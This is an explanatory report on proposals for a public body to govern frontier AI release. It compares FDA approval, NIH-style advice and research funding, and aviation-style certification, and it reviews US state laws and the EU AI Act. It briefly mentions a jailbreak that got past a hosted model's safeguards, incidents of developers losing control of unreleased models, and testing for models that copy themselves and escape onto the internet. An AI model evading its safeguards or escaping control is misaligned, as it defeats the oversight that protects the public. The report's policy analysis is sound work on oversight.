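# An FDA or an NIH for AI? Proposals for a public body to govern model release, and the dispute over the comparison

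## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and what could a public body change?

In the United States and Europe, the company that builds a powerful AI model normally decides whether others may use it, and on what terms. Some researchers, politicians and AI companies want a public body to make that decision, or at least inform it. They usually compare this body to an existing institution. One is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether a drug may be sold. Another is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, which also convenes experts to judge evidence. Other proposals are based on the national laboratories, which are federally funded research centres such as Los Alamos, or on a research commons, in which researchers from many institutions share computing, models, data and staff under common rules.

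### What counts as a frontier model

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms build such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and alter it with further training.

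"Near the highest capability" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training instead. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

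Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Its strength came largely from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from extra computation when answering. Computing power is also hard to count. If a developer uses one model to write training material for another, it is unclear whether the computation used to produce that material counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to companies, based for instance on their yearly spending on AI research. The states' revenue test does this to a small extent.

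### Forms of release, and which of them a developer can undo

A new model usually reaches people in stages, starting with the developer's own staff. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Internal use does not count as deployment, and neither does giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing. Internal use also carries risks, since someone may steal the weights or the developer may lose control of the model. The law therefore requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

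The next stage is often a limited preview. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes one from April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and the preview was meant to let these companies repair their own systems first. Such previews were becoming common by then, according to *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, about an article in TIME.

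In a hosted service, the developer keeps the model's weights on computers it controls or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. Anthropic released Mythos to the public this way on 9 June 2026 as Fable 5, with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model. Three days later, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. The White House used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no simpler way to comply, so it withdrew both products entirely. The withdrawal showed that a developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once.

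Downloadable weights are different. Once a developer publishes them, the result is an open-weight model, and anyone may copy the file. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, force an update on them or stop their owners from training the safeguards away. Of the four forms, this is the one that nobody can reverse. (Reversal has limits elsewhere too. Closing a preview or a hosted service ends access, but it does nothing about software flaws that users have already found and exploited with the model's help.)

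Open-weight models also limit what any refusal can achieve. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, and infers that an open equivalent of Mythos would exist within a year. It concludes that governments should put less effort into restricting access and more into patching software. The inference is plausible for capabilities that several developers are close to reaching, and it implies that keeping one closed model off the market mostly delays access to them. Months of warning could still help a hospital or a power company with old software a good deal.

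### How developers and governments share the decision in late 2026

The developer starts with its own document, usually called a safety framework, which names the capabilities it would consider dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards it would add if a model crossed one. Before release, staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They compare the results with the thresholds and add any safeguards the framework calls for, and managers then decide whether to release the model. The company decides whether and how far outside testers take part. In the findings attached to SB 53, California's legislators accepted that major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

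The company therefore sets the standard, runs the tests and judges the results. The tests can still be good, and the company knows its model better than anyone. But it loses money every week that release is delayed, and a rival's launch can change how much more testing it thinks is worthwhile.

The US government's role before release depends mostly on developers' agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models in partnership with their developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the White House's June 2026 executive order as focused on "voluntary preclearance". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), however, treats approval before release as already, in effect, the Trump administration's approach. Both descriptions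 can be right, because a company that watched Anthropic withdraw two products after an export-control order may prefer to ask permission even if no statute requires it.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

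### What the EU and the states require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the European Commission about those models, and to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and its risks before putting it on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

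California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. Only the Illinois law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
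| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed in March 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026; takes effect in January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The state laws do not require a pause either. A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can release the report and the model at the same time. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* comes closest to a permit on paper, because it bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement is a form of registration. It covers the company's identity, owners and contact people, along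 with a duty to pay a share of the office's costs, and does not address whether a particular model is safe.

The European procedure has more force because signatories submit their report before release and the Commission can act on it, but the company does not have to wait for approval. Under Article 93, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests any measure. If the provider offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. The Act also requires pre-market checks for "high-risk" systems, such as those built into regulated products, but these checks concern particular applications of AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

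A power to recall AI models is most effective when the provider hosts the model and can turn it off. It does little for an open-weight model, because an order to the provider does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

The penalties also differ in scale. New York and Illinois cap theirs at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, and the European maximum would be $15 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the two states' cap is still $3 million per violation, while the European maximum rises to $1.5 billion.

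The state laws were deliberately modest. California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the newer bill's approach "very light-touch". Illinois's audit goes further, but the auditor checks the developer's compliance, much of it with a framework the developer wrote. Khan finds the same weakness in a federal plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. An auditor who tests a company against its own framework, Khan argues, cannot establish whether the published report is complete or whether the company blacked out more than it needed to.

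Congress could change this. According to Hashim and colleagues, as of 4 December 2026 three proposed federal laws would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

### Four things a public body can do

A public body could enter this process in several ways, and advocates do not always specify which they have in mind.

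A public body could have the power to permit or refuse a model's release. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until it has run the required tests and a government body has approved the product. Licensing is a related rule that covers activities, so a company would need government permission to train or release models at all. Under either rule, the company must wait if the government has not responded.

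A public body can examine the evidence and advise, leaving the decision to someone else. The EU already has such a body, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Advice can also come with compulsory testing, and is then easily mistaken for approval. OpenAI's plan would require developers to submit frontier models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block them, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed government testing.

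A public body can fund research into the tests that release decisions would depend on. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Whatever its legal powers, an agency cannot hold models to a standard that no one knows how to measure, and developing those measurements requires funding.

Finally, a public body can run its own laboratory, with government staff testing models on government computers. The US government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no company can match, but it lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and the people who know how to use them. Khan suggests that a government-run service might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier AI companies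 to examine.

The four institutions that lend their names to the proposals combine these functions differently.

| Institution | Permit or refuse | Advise | Fund research | Run its own laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Yes, its central power over drugs | Yes, through guidance to companies | A little | Some, though drug makers run the main trials |
| NIH | No | Yes, through expert panels | Yes, its largest activity | Yes, on a smaller scale than its grants |
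| National laboratories | No | Yes, mainly to government | Little; they mostly receive funds | Yes, their main activity |
| Research commons | No | Possible, through shared findings | In kind, with computing, data and models | Shared facilities |

The FDA can keep a product off the market, while the NIH does not approve products at all, so "an FDA for AI" and "an NIH for AI" are different proposals, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. An FDA-style body would block a model's release until its developer had shown enough evidence. An NIH-style body would fund the work of producing that evidence, or gather experts to interpret it, but the developer could release the model whatever they concluded unless another agency had the power to stop it.

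## How does the FDA decide whether a drug may be sold?

The FDA can keep a new drug off the market because section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* bars anyone from selling it across state lines until the government has approved an application for it. The sale is illegal even if no one has evidence that the drug does harm. The drug's sponsor, meaning whoever is seeking approval, has the burden of proving that the drug is safe and that it works. A federal court restated this rule in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (OpenJurist), a dispute over a refused application.

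### Testing before the application

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals to learn what it does in a living body and at what dose it becomes poisonous. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the animal data, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, but the company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

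The team that examines these plans includes a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist, according to *Step 3*, an FDA public guide to clinical research. The team can delay or stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold, for example if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the trial. When it does impose a hold, the law requires it to give its reasons in writing and, if asked to lift the hold, to answer within 30 days.

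Trials in people normally run in three phases. The figures below are the FDA's.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit, gather more safety data, design phase 3 | About 33% |
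| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits patients, and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |

In a typical phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two groups. One gets the drug, and the other gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. Since the groups are otherwise alike, a large enough difference in how they fare is evidence that the drug caused it.

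The company and the agency can also agree in advance on the trial's endpoint, which is what the trial will measure, such as survival after five years. If that outcome would take too long to observe, researchers can measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks. If the two sides agree on the trial's design and size, they put the agreement in writing. After testing begins, the agency can change the agreement without the company's consent only if the head of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. This rule helps protect the company from stricter requirements partway through a long trial.

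Multiplying the three shares in the table gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 in 100. Other estimates are a little higher. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined figures from 25 publications and found an average success rate of about 9% for drugs entering trials in the 2010s, with data ending in 2017. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and a high failure rate supports their case. But IQVIA, which sells data and services to drug makers, reports a similar figure. Its *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a composite success rate of 10.8% for 2023, and IQVIA (2026) describes success rates as holding steady.

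Most of these failures happen before a company applies to the FDA for approval, usually because the company drops the drug after seeing its trial results. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of the failures to biological causes, mainly that the drug did not work well enough or was not safe, and the rest to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons.

### The application and the staff review

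If a drug still looks promising after phase 3, the company files for approval. The application must contain full reports of the studies on safety and effectiveness, including any with unfavorable results. It also covers the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and controls, and proposed label. FDA staff then check the company's analysis and do their own, which sometimes contradicts it.

The statute gives the agency 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, and lets the two agree to a longer period. In practice they follow a different timetable, set out in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The agency takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to act within six months if the drug has priority, usually because it could greatly improve the treatment of a serious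 disease, and within ten months otherwise. The whole review therefore takes about eight or twelve months, and a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses a deadline.

The agency mostly keeps to this timetable. The median time from submission to approval for novel products was 11.7 months in 2024, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reported that the 2025 medians again matched the goals. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) counts 46 novel drugs approved in 2025 by the agency's main drug centre, 44 of them on time.

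That last figure makes the agency look somewhat better than it should, because it covers only approved drugs and so leaves out late reviews that ended in refusal or had not ended. RBC Capital Markets analysts, cited by PharmaVoice, put missed deadlines at 11% in 2025, a year of mass layoffs at the agency and a government shutdown, compared with a usual 4%. They put rejections at 15%, compared with 10%. The FDA's statement that 85% of the novel drugs it approved in 2025 passed in the first round of review also leaves out drugs it did not approve. Of all the applications that companies filed in fiscal year 2024, the agency's preliminary figures show that 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones passed in the first round.

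In 2025 the FDA also began a voucher scheme that aims to cut some reviews to one or two months. Its first completed action was the relaunch of Augmentin XR, a version of a long-established antibiotic, so it is weak evidence of how quickly reviewers could assess an unfamiliar drug.

### User fees

The timetable comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which Congress passed in 1992, when reviews often took two years or more. Under the act, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA discusses new goals with industry, patient groups and others. In fiscal year 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

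One worry about the fees is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The fees don't directly reward approval, since a company pays whether or not its drug is approved, and the FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting it. Another concern is that deadlines rush reviews. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. The fees did make reviews considerably faster, and the FDA might have struggled to hire enough reviewers if it had relied on annual appropriations.

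### The advisory committee

Before deciding, the FDA may consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside medical and scientific experts with some patient, consumer and industry representatives. The members weigh the evidence together and vote, but the FDA does not have to follow their advice. Permanent members usually serve for several years, and temporary members with relevant expertise join them for particular meetings, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The meetings are public except in rare cases, and trial results that would otherwise stay confidential are sometimes disclosed there.

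Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's later action matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare with it (88%). Among drugs seeking their first approval, the FDA eventually approved 142 of the 147 that received a positive vote (97%). It also approved 20 of the 60 that received a negative vote, so it followed only 67% of the negative votes.

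The FDA eventually went against a third of its experts' negative votes, but mostly after the first year. One year after the vote, it had followed 85% of the positive votes and 88% of the negative ones. For approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. That was long enough for new evidence to arrive in many cases, so the later approvals do not show that the agency simply ignored its experts. However, it seldom took the new evidence back to the committee. Daval and colleagues found only eight repeat votes in twelve years, and in six of them a committee that had first voted no changed its answer to yes.

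It is harder to tell how much the committees influence the outcome. A rate of 88% could mean that experts persuade the agency, that they predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA picks the members and words the question with an answer in mind. Daval and colleagues mention all three possibilities, but a count of votes cannot distinguish between them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets the rarity of repeat meetings as a way for the agency to protect its reputation before controversial reversals. That may be true, but the voting data do not establish the agency's motive.

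The FDA also uses advisory committees less than it once did. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

The best-known break between the agency and its advisers came in 2021 over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that its maker, Biogen, sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two phase 3 trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. It later analysed a fuller set of data and argued that one of the trials had succeeded. Ten of the eleven committee members voted against approval. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, under a faster procedure called accelerated approval. That procedure allowed the agency to rely on a surrogate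 endpoint, in this case the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. The FDA had not asked the committee whether clearing amyloid was sufficient evidence that patients would benefit.

Several committee members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval possibly the worst he could remember the FDA making. (Kesselheim also worked on the study by Daval and colleagues, though its counts rest on public records.) Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. Sales stayed very low, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would discontinue the drug. The committee could not stop the approval, but its public vote gave doctors and insurers a reason to doubt the decision.

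### What the agency may refuse, and who can overrule it

The FDA may refuse an application only on grounds listed in the statute. These include inadequate safety tests, results that fail to show the drug is safe, a factory that cannot reliably make it, and a false or misleading label. The agency can also refuse solely because it has too little information to judge safety, or because the application lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its label claims. The U.S. Code defines substantial evidence as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The agency has usually wanted two such studies, though the law lets it accept one with confirmatory evidence.

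The FDA must approve a drug if it finds that none of the statutory grounds for refusal applies. A high price is not one of those grounds, and neither is the existence of a better drug. The agency has plenty of room for judgment about safety, since every drug has side effects and reviewers weigh them against the benefits. They may accept hair loss and a risk of infection in a cancer treatment that prolongs life, but would never accept them in a headache pill.

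When reviewers are not satisfied, they send the company a complete response letter explaining what is wrong. In 2025 the agency's main drug centre sent 19 of these letters, about 18 novel drugs. Most companies then supply more data or drop the drug. A company that thinks the FDA is mistaken can insist on a hearing, and *Refusal to approve an application* (2012), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the agency to give it written notice of the opportunity.

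After a final refusal, the company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so judges mainly check whether the agency followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its conclusion, rather than deciding again whether the drug works. The agency's order stays in effect during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

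### The label, off-label use and surveillance after sale

The FDA approves a drug for the uses named on its label, which also gives the dose, the known risks and any warnings. A company that wants to add a use must apply again with evidence for it. Major changes to the product also need approval in advance. In fiscal year 2024 the agency received 1,411 applications for manufacturing changes that needed such approval, and it aims to act on applications of this kind within four months.

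The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a disease or age group, or at a dose, that the label does not mention. This off-label prescribing is often sensible, for instance in children or in rare cancers where nobody has run a large trial, but companies face tight restrictions on promoting it. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated in 2006 that off-label uses made up about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States, and that most of those uses had little or no scientific support. The approval system therefore controls which drugs enter the market far more tightly than how doctors use them.

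Even a good trial misses rare harms. Suppose a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, and all 3,000 people in a large phase 3 trial take the drug. The chance that none of them suffers it is about 74% (0.9999^3,000). If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer it. The FDA therefore keeps collecting evidence of harm after a drug is in use, which is called post-market surveillance, and it can restrict or withdraw the drug. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and the agency searches insurance and medical records for patterns that nobody has reported. It can also require further trials after approval, called phase 4 trials.

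If new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe or does not work, the FDA can withdraw its approval after offering the company a hearing. If the drug poses an imminent danger to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary may not delegate this power. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, observes in its work on FDA-style rules for AI that the FDA has the most leverage before approval, when a company can earn nothing from the drug without the agency's consent, and less afterwards, when the company has revenue to defend.

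### How the agency acquired this power

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, the first broad federal drug law, banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require drugs to be approved. The government had to find the banned drugs on the market and prove its case in court.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison chemically related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors had a legal basis to seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir" instead of a "solution", and "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

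Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A company now had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The default, however, favoured the company: its application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period. (OpenAI's 2026 plan for testing frontier models has a similar default.)

The sedative thalidomide exposed the weakness of that arrangement. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors there and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, typically shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data poor and repeatedly asked the applicant, Richardson-Merrell, for more. Each request restarted the 60-day review period, and the drug never reached American pharmacies. But the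 company had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as "investigational" samples, which the law barely controlled, and a small number of American children were affected.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 reversed the default, so that no drug could be sold without the FDA's explicit approval. They also tightened control over trials in people and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Congress passed the amendments in response to the thalidomide disaster, but the efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. That requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's long investigation of the drug industry's high prices and doubtful claims.

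The new standard applied to older drugs too. Existing approvals stood, but manufacturers had two years to produce substantial evidence of effectiveness, according to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw. In the review that followed, the FDA found about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

### The FDA as a producer of information

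A doctor who gives a drug to a dozen patients and sees eight recover has learned very little about whether it works, because six or seven might have recovered without it. Only a controlled trial can settle that, and trials are expensive. Before 1962 a company had little reason to pay for one, since an honest result could only hurt a drug that was already selling well. The approval requirement changed this by making companies run a trial before they could sell a drug.

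For this reason, Carpenter and the AI Now Institute consider reliable information about drugs central to what the FDA achieves. In *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the agency, Carpenter argues that control over market entry also gave it power over ideas. Its rules helped make the three-phase sequence and the controlled trial the normal way to test a medicine, and helped define "effective". Carpenter has also argued that approval supports the market, because doctors and patients who cannot judge a drug themselves will use it more confidently if someone trustworthy has checked it.

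The AI Now Institute, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, says the drug industry was once largely opaque. Over time the FDA made companies invest in research and keep records, published material from their submissions alongside its own analyses, and maintained public databases of trials and side effects. A field of expertise grew up around this evidence. Insurers use the evidence to decide what to pay for, and rival companies learn from it which approaches fail.

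Off-label prescribing offers a rough check on the argument. A company can often sell a drug for an unapproved use without running a trial for that use, and Radley and colleagues found little evidence for such uses. The comparison is imperfect because some of these uses involve too few patients for a good trial under any rules. But together with the review of pre-1962 drugs, it suggests that companies would have produced much less evidence if their sales had not depended on it.

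When the FDA turns down a drug, it explains why in a complete response letter to the company. For most of its history it kept these letters confidential, so the public could not read its reasons, and companies could describe a refusal to investors in their own words. It began publishing the letters in September 2025.

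## What have proposals for an FDA for AI asked for?

Proposals to regulate software the way the FDA regulates drugs date back to at least 2016, and most copy only part of the drug system. Some keep the ban on unapproved sales, while others keep the tests but let the company release its software whatever the results.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, posted *An FDA for Algorithms* in 2016 and published it in the *Administrative Law Review* the next year. The paper covers programs that learn from data, such as those that steer self-driving cars. Engineers often cannot predict or explain what such a program does, and after an accident it may be hard to say who was at fault. Lawsuits and prosecutions come only after the harm. Tutt therefore wanted a federal agency that could keep an algorithm off the market until trials had shown it to be safe and effective. The agency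 could also require disclosures and restrict how people used an algorithm once it was on sale.

The agency would first sort algorithms by design, complexity and capacity for harm, and would require approval only for some. Tutt sketched a scale from programs that follow fixed instructions to "black box" systems that nobody can reliably predict or explain. Two higher classes, hypothetical in 2016, were for programs that could pass as human in conversation and programs that could improve themselves. Tutt also described lighter versions of the agency, which would only set standards or require companies to disclose how their programs work.

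Tutt's plan copies more of drug law than almost any later one, because it requires proof that the product works. That requirement is reasonable for a self-driving car, since the maker can specify the car's task and an agency can count how often the car completes it without a crash, but a general-purpose model has no single task. Tutt wrote before such models were on the market and left the design of the trials mostly to the agency.

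### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write.

Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before a company deploys a model widely, for example to 100 million people. The company would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms. Marcus also wanted public money for research into safer kinds of AI, and an agency that would monitor models after release and could recall them.

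Altman asked for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. It would test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check that companies met the standards.

Marcus's review would apply to a product at the point of mass release, as drug approval does. Altman's licence would apply to the developer's work, so the agency could stop a company from building large models, even ones it never meant to sell. His licence most resembles a permit to run a nuclear plant. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted neither and argued for rules on particular uses of AI.

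That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in a two-page framework. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which would grant licences on conditions such as testing before deployment and reporting incidents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies recalls in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models in this period, and contrasts this with the later federal hostility to regulation. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

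Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different design in 2025. Their bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without taking part, but the bill set no score that the system had to reach. It put off the question of approval until the tests had produced results, and its stated purpose was to give Congress data so that later decisions about regulation would rest on "empirical testing".

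### Two attempts to separate the FDA's functions

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote *Safe before sale* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in December 2023. They studied how the FDA oversees the riskiest medical devices, including software devices, and asked which parts of that oversight would suit foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which others adapt to many tasks. Devices are a better comparison than pills in one respect, because makers keep updating the software after approval.

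Stein and Dunlop recommended approval gates at several points in a model's life, with the strictest checks for the newest and most dangerous models. At each gate, the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough to proceed. The regulator would have its own access to the model and the evidence, with help from outside evaluators, and fees from developers would help pay for the work. Oversight would continue after release. The paper gives general principles but does not set a pass mark for any gate, and it would need much more detail before it could become a statute.

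The AI Now Institute's 2024 report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, is more reserved about the comparison. Based on discussions with experts on the FDA, it takes no position on whether the United States should set up an equivalent agency for AI. It examines which of the FDA's functions would be useful and where they might go. It highlights efficacy as well as control over market entry and the production of evidence. Debates about AI regulation concentrate on safety, but the FDA also assesses whether a product does what its maker says. That assessment requires a stated purpose, which developers of general-purpose models rarely give.

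A government could act on this without creating an agency. One existing regulator could require companies that sell hiring tools or medical chatbots to show that their products work as advertised, and another could collect reports of harm. These measures would do little about a model that helps someone build a weapon, since nobody markets a model for that use and the model can be dangerous whether or not it does its advertised tasks well.

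### *Certified Safe*: approval that begins before training

The most complete proposal for approval regulation is *Certified Safe* (2024). It opens with the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 and argues that AI is in a similar position to drugs before that disaster, with safety tests left to the makers. Most of its mechanisms, however, come from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it.

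In aviation, the FAA and the manufacturer decide early which safety rules apply to the design, a list called the certification basis. If the aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the agency writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how to show that the aircraft meets each rule, by analysis, ground tests or flight tests. This arrangement suits a product whose dangers depend on its design, and lets the two sides resolve unexpected problems while the manufacturer can still change the aircraft.

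Under *Certified Safe*, a developer enters the process when it plans to train a model with more than some large amount of computation.

| Stage | What the developer does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Describes the model, the timetable and how capable it expects the model to become; puts agreed safety and security measures in place | Verifies the measures and grants or withholds a Training Authorization |
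| During training | Trains under monitoring; plans experiments to meet each requirement | Writes the requirements for legal release, called the Certification Basis |
| After training | Carries out the experiments | Verifies them and checks the results against the requirements |
| Release | Releases the model only on the permitted terms | Issues a deployment card with those terms, and instructions for continued safety |
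| After release | Keeps up the required safety and security measures | Continues oversight |

Suppose one requirement is that a model must not substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer might propose a trial in which some volunteers plan harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and others use only a search engine. If both sides accept the trial and the model passes, it has met that requirement of the Certification Basis. The developer gets its deployment card only when the model has met every requirement.

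The Training Authorization roughly corresponds to the FDA's check on a drug before its first trial in people, but that trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, whereas an AI developer would have to wait for explicit approval. *Certified Safe* requires the first approval this early because some of the risk arises before release. Someone could steal the weights during training, or the company could start using the model internally without telling anyone. A regulator that first saw the model just before release could not prevent either.

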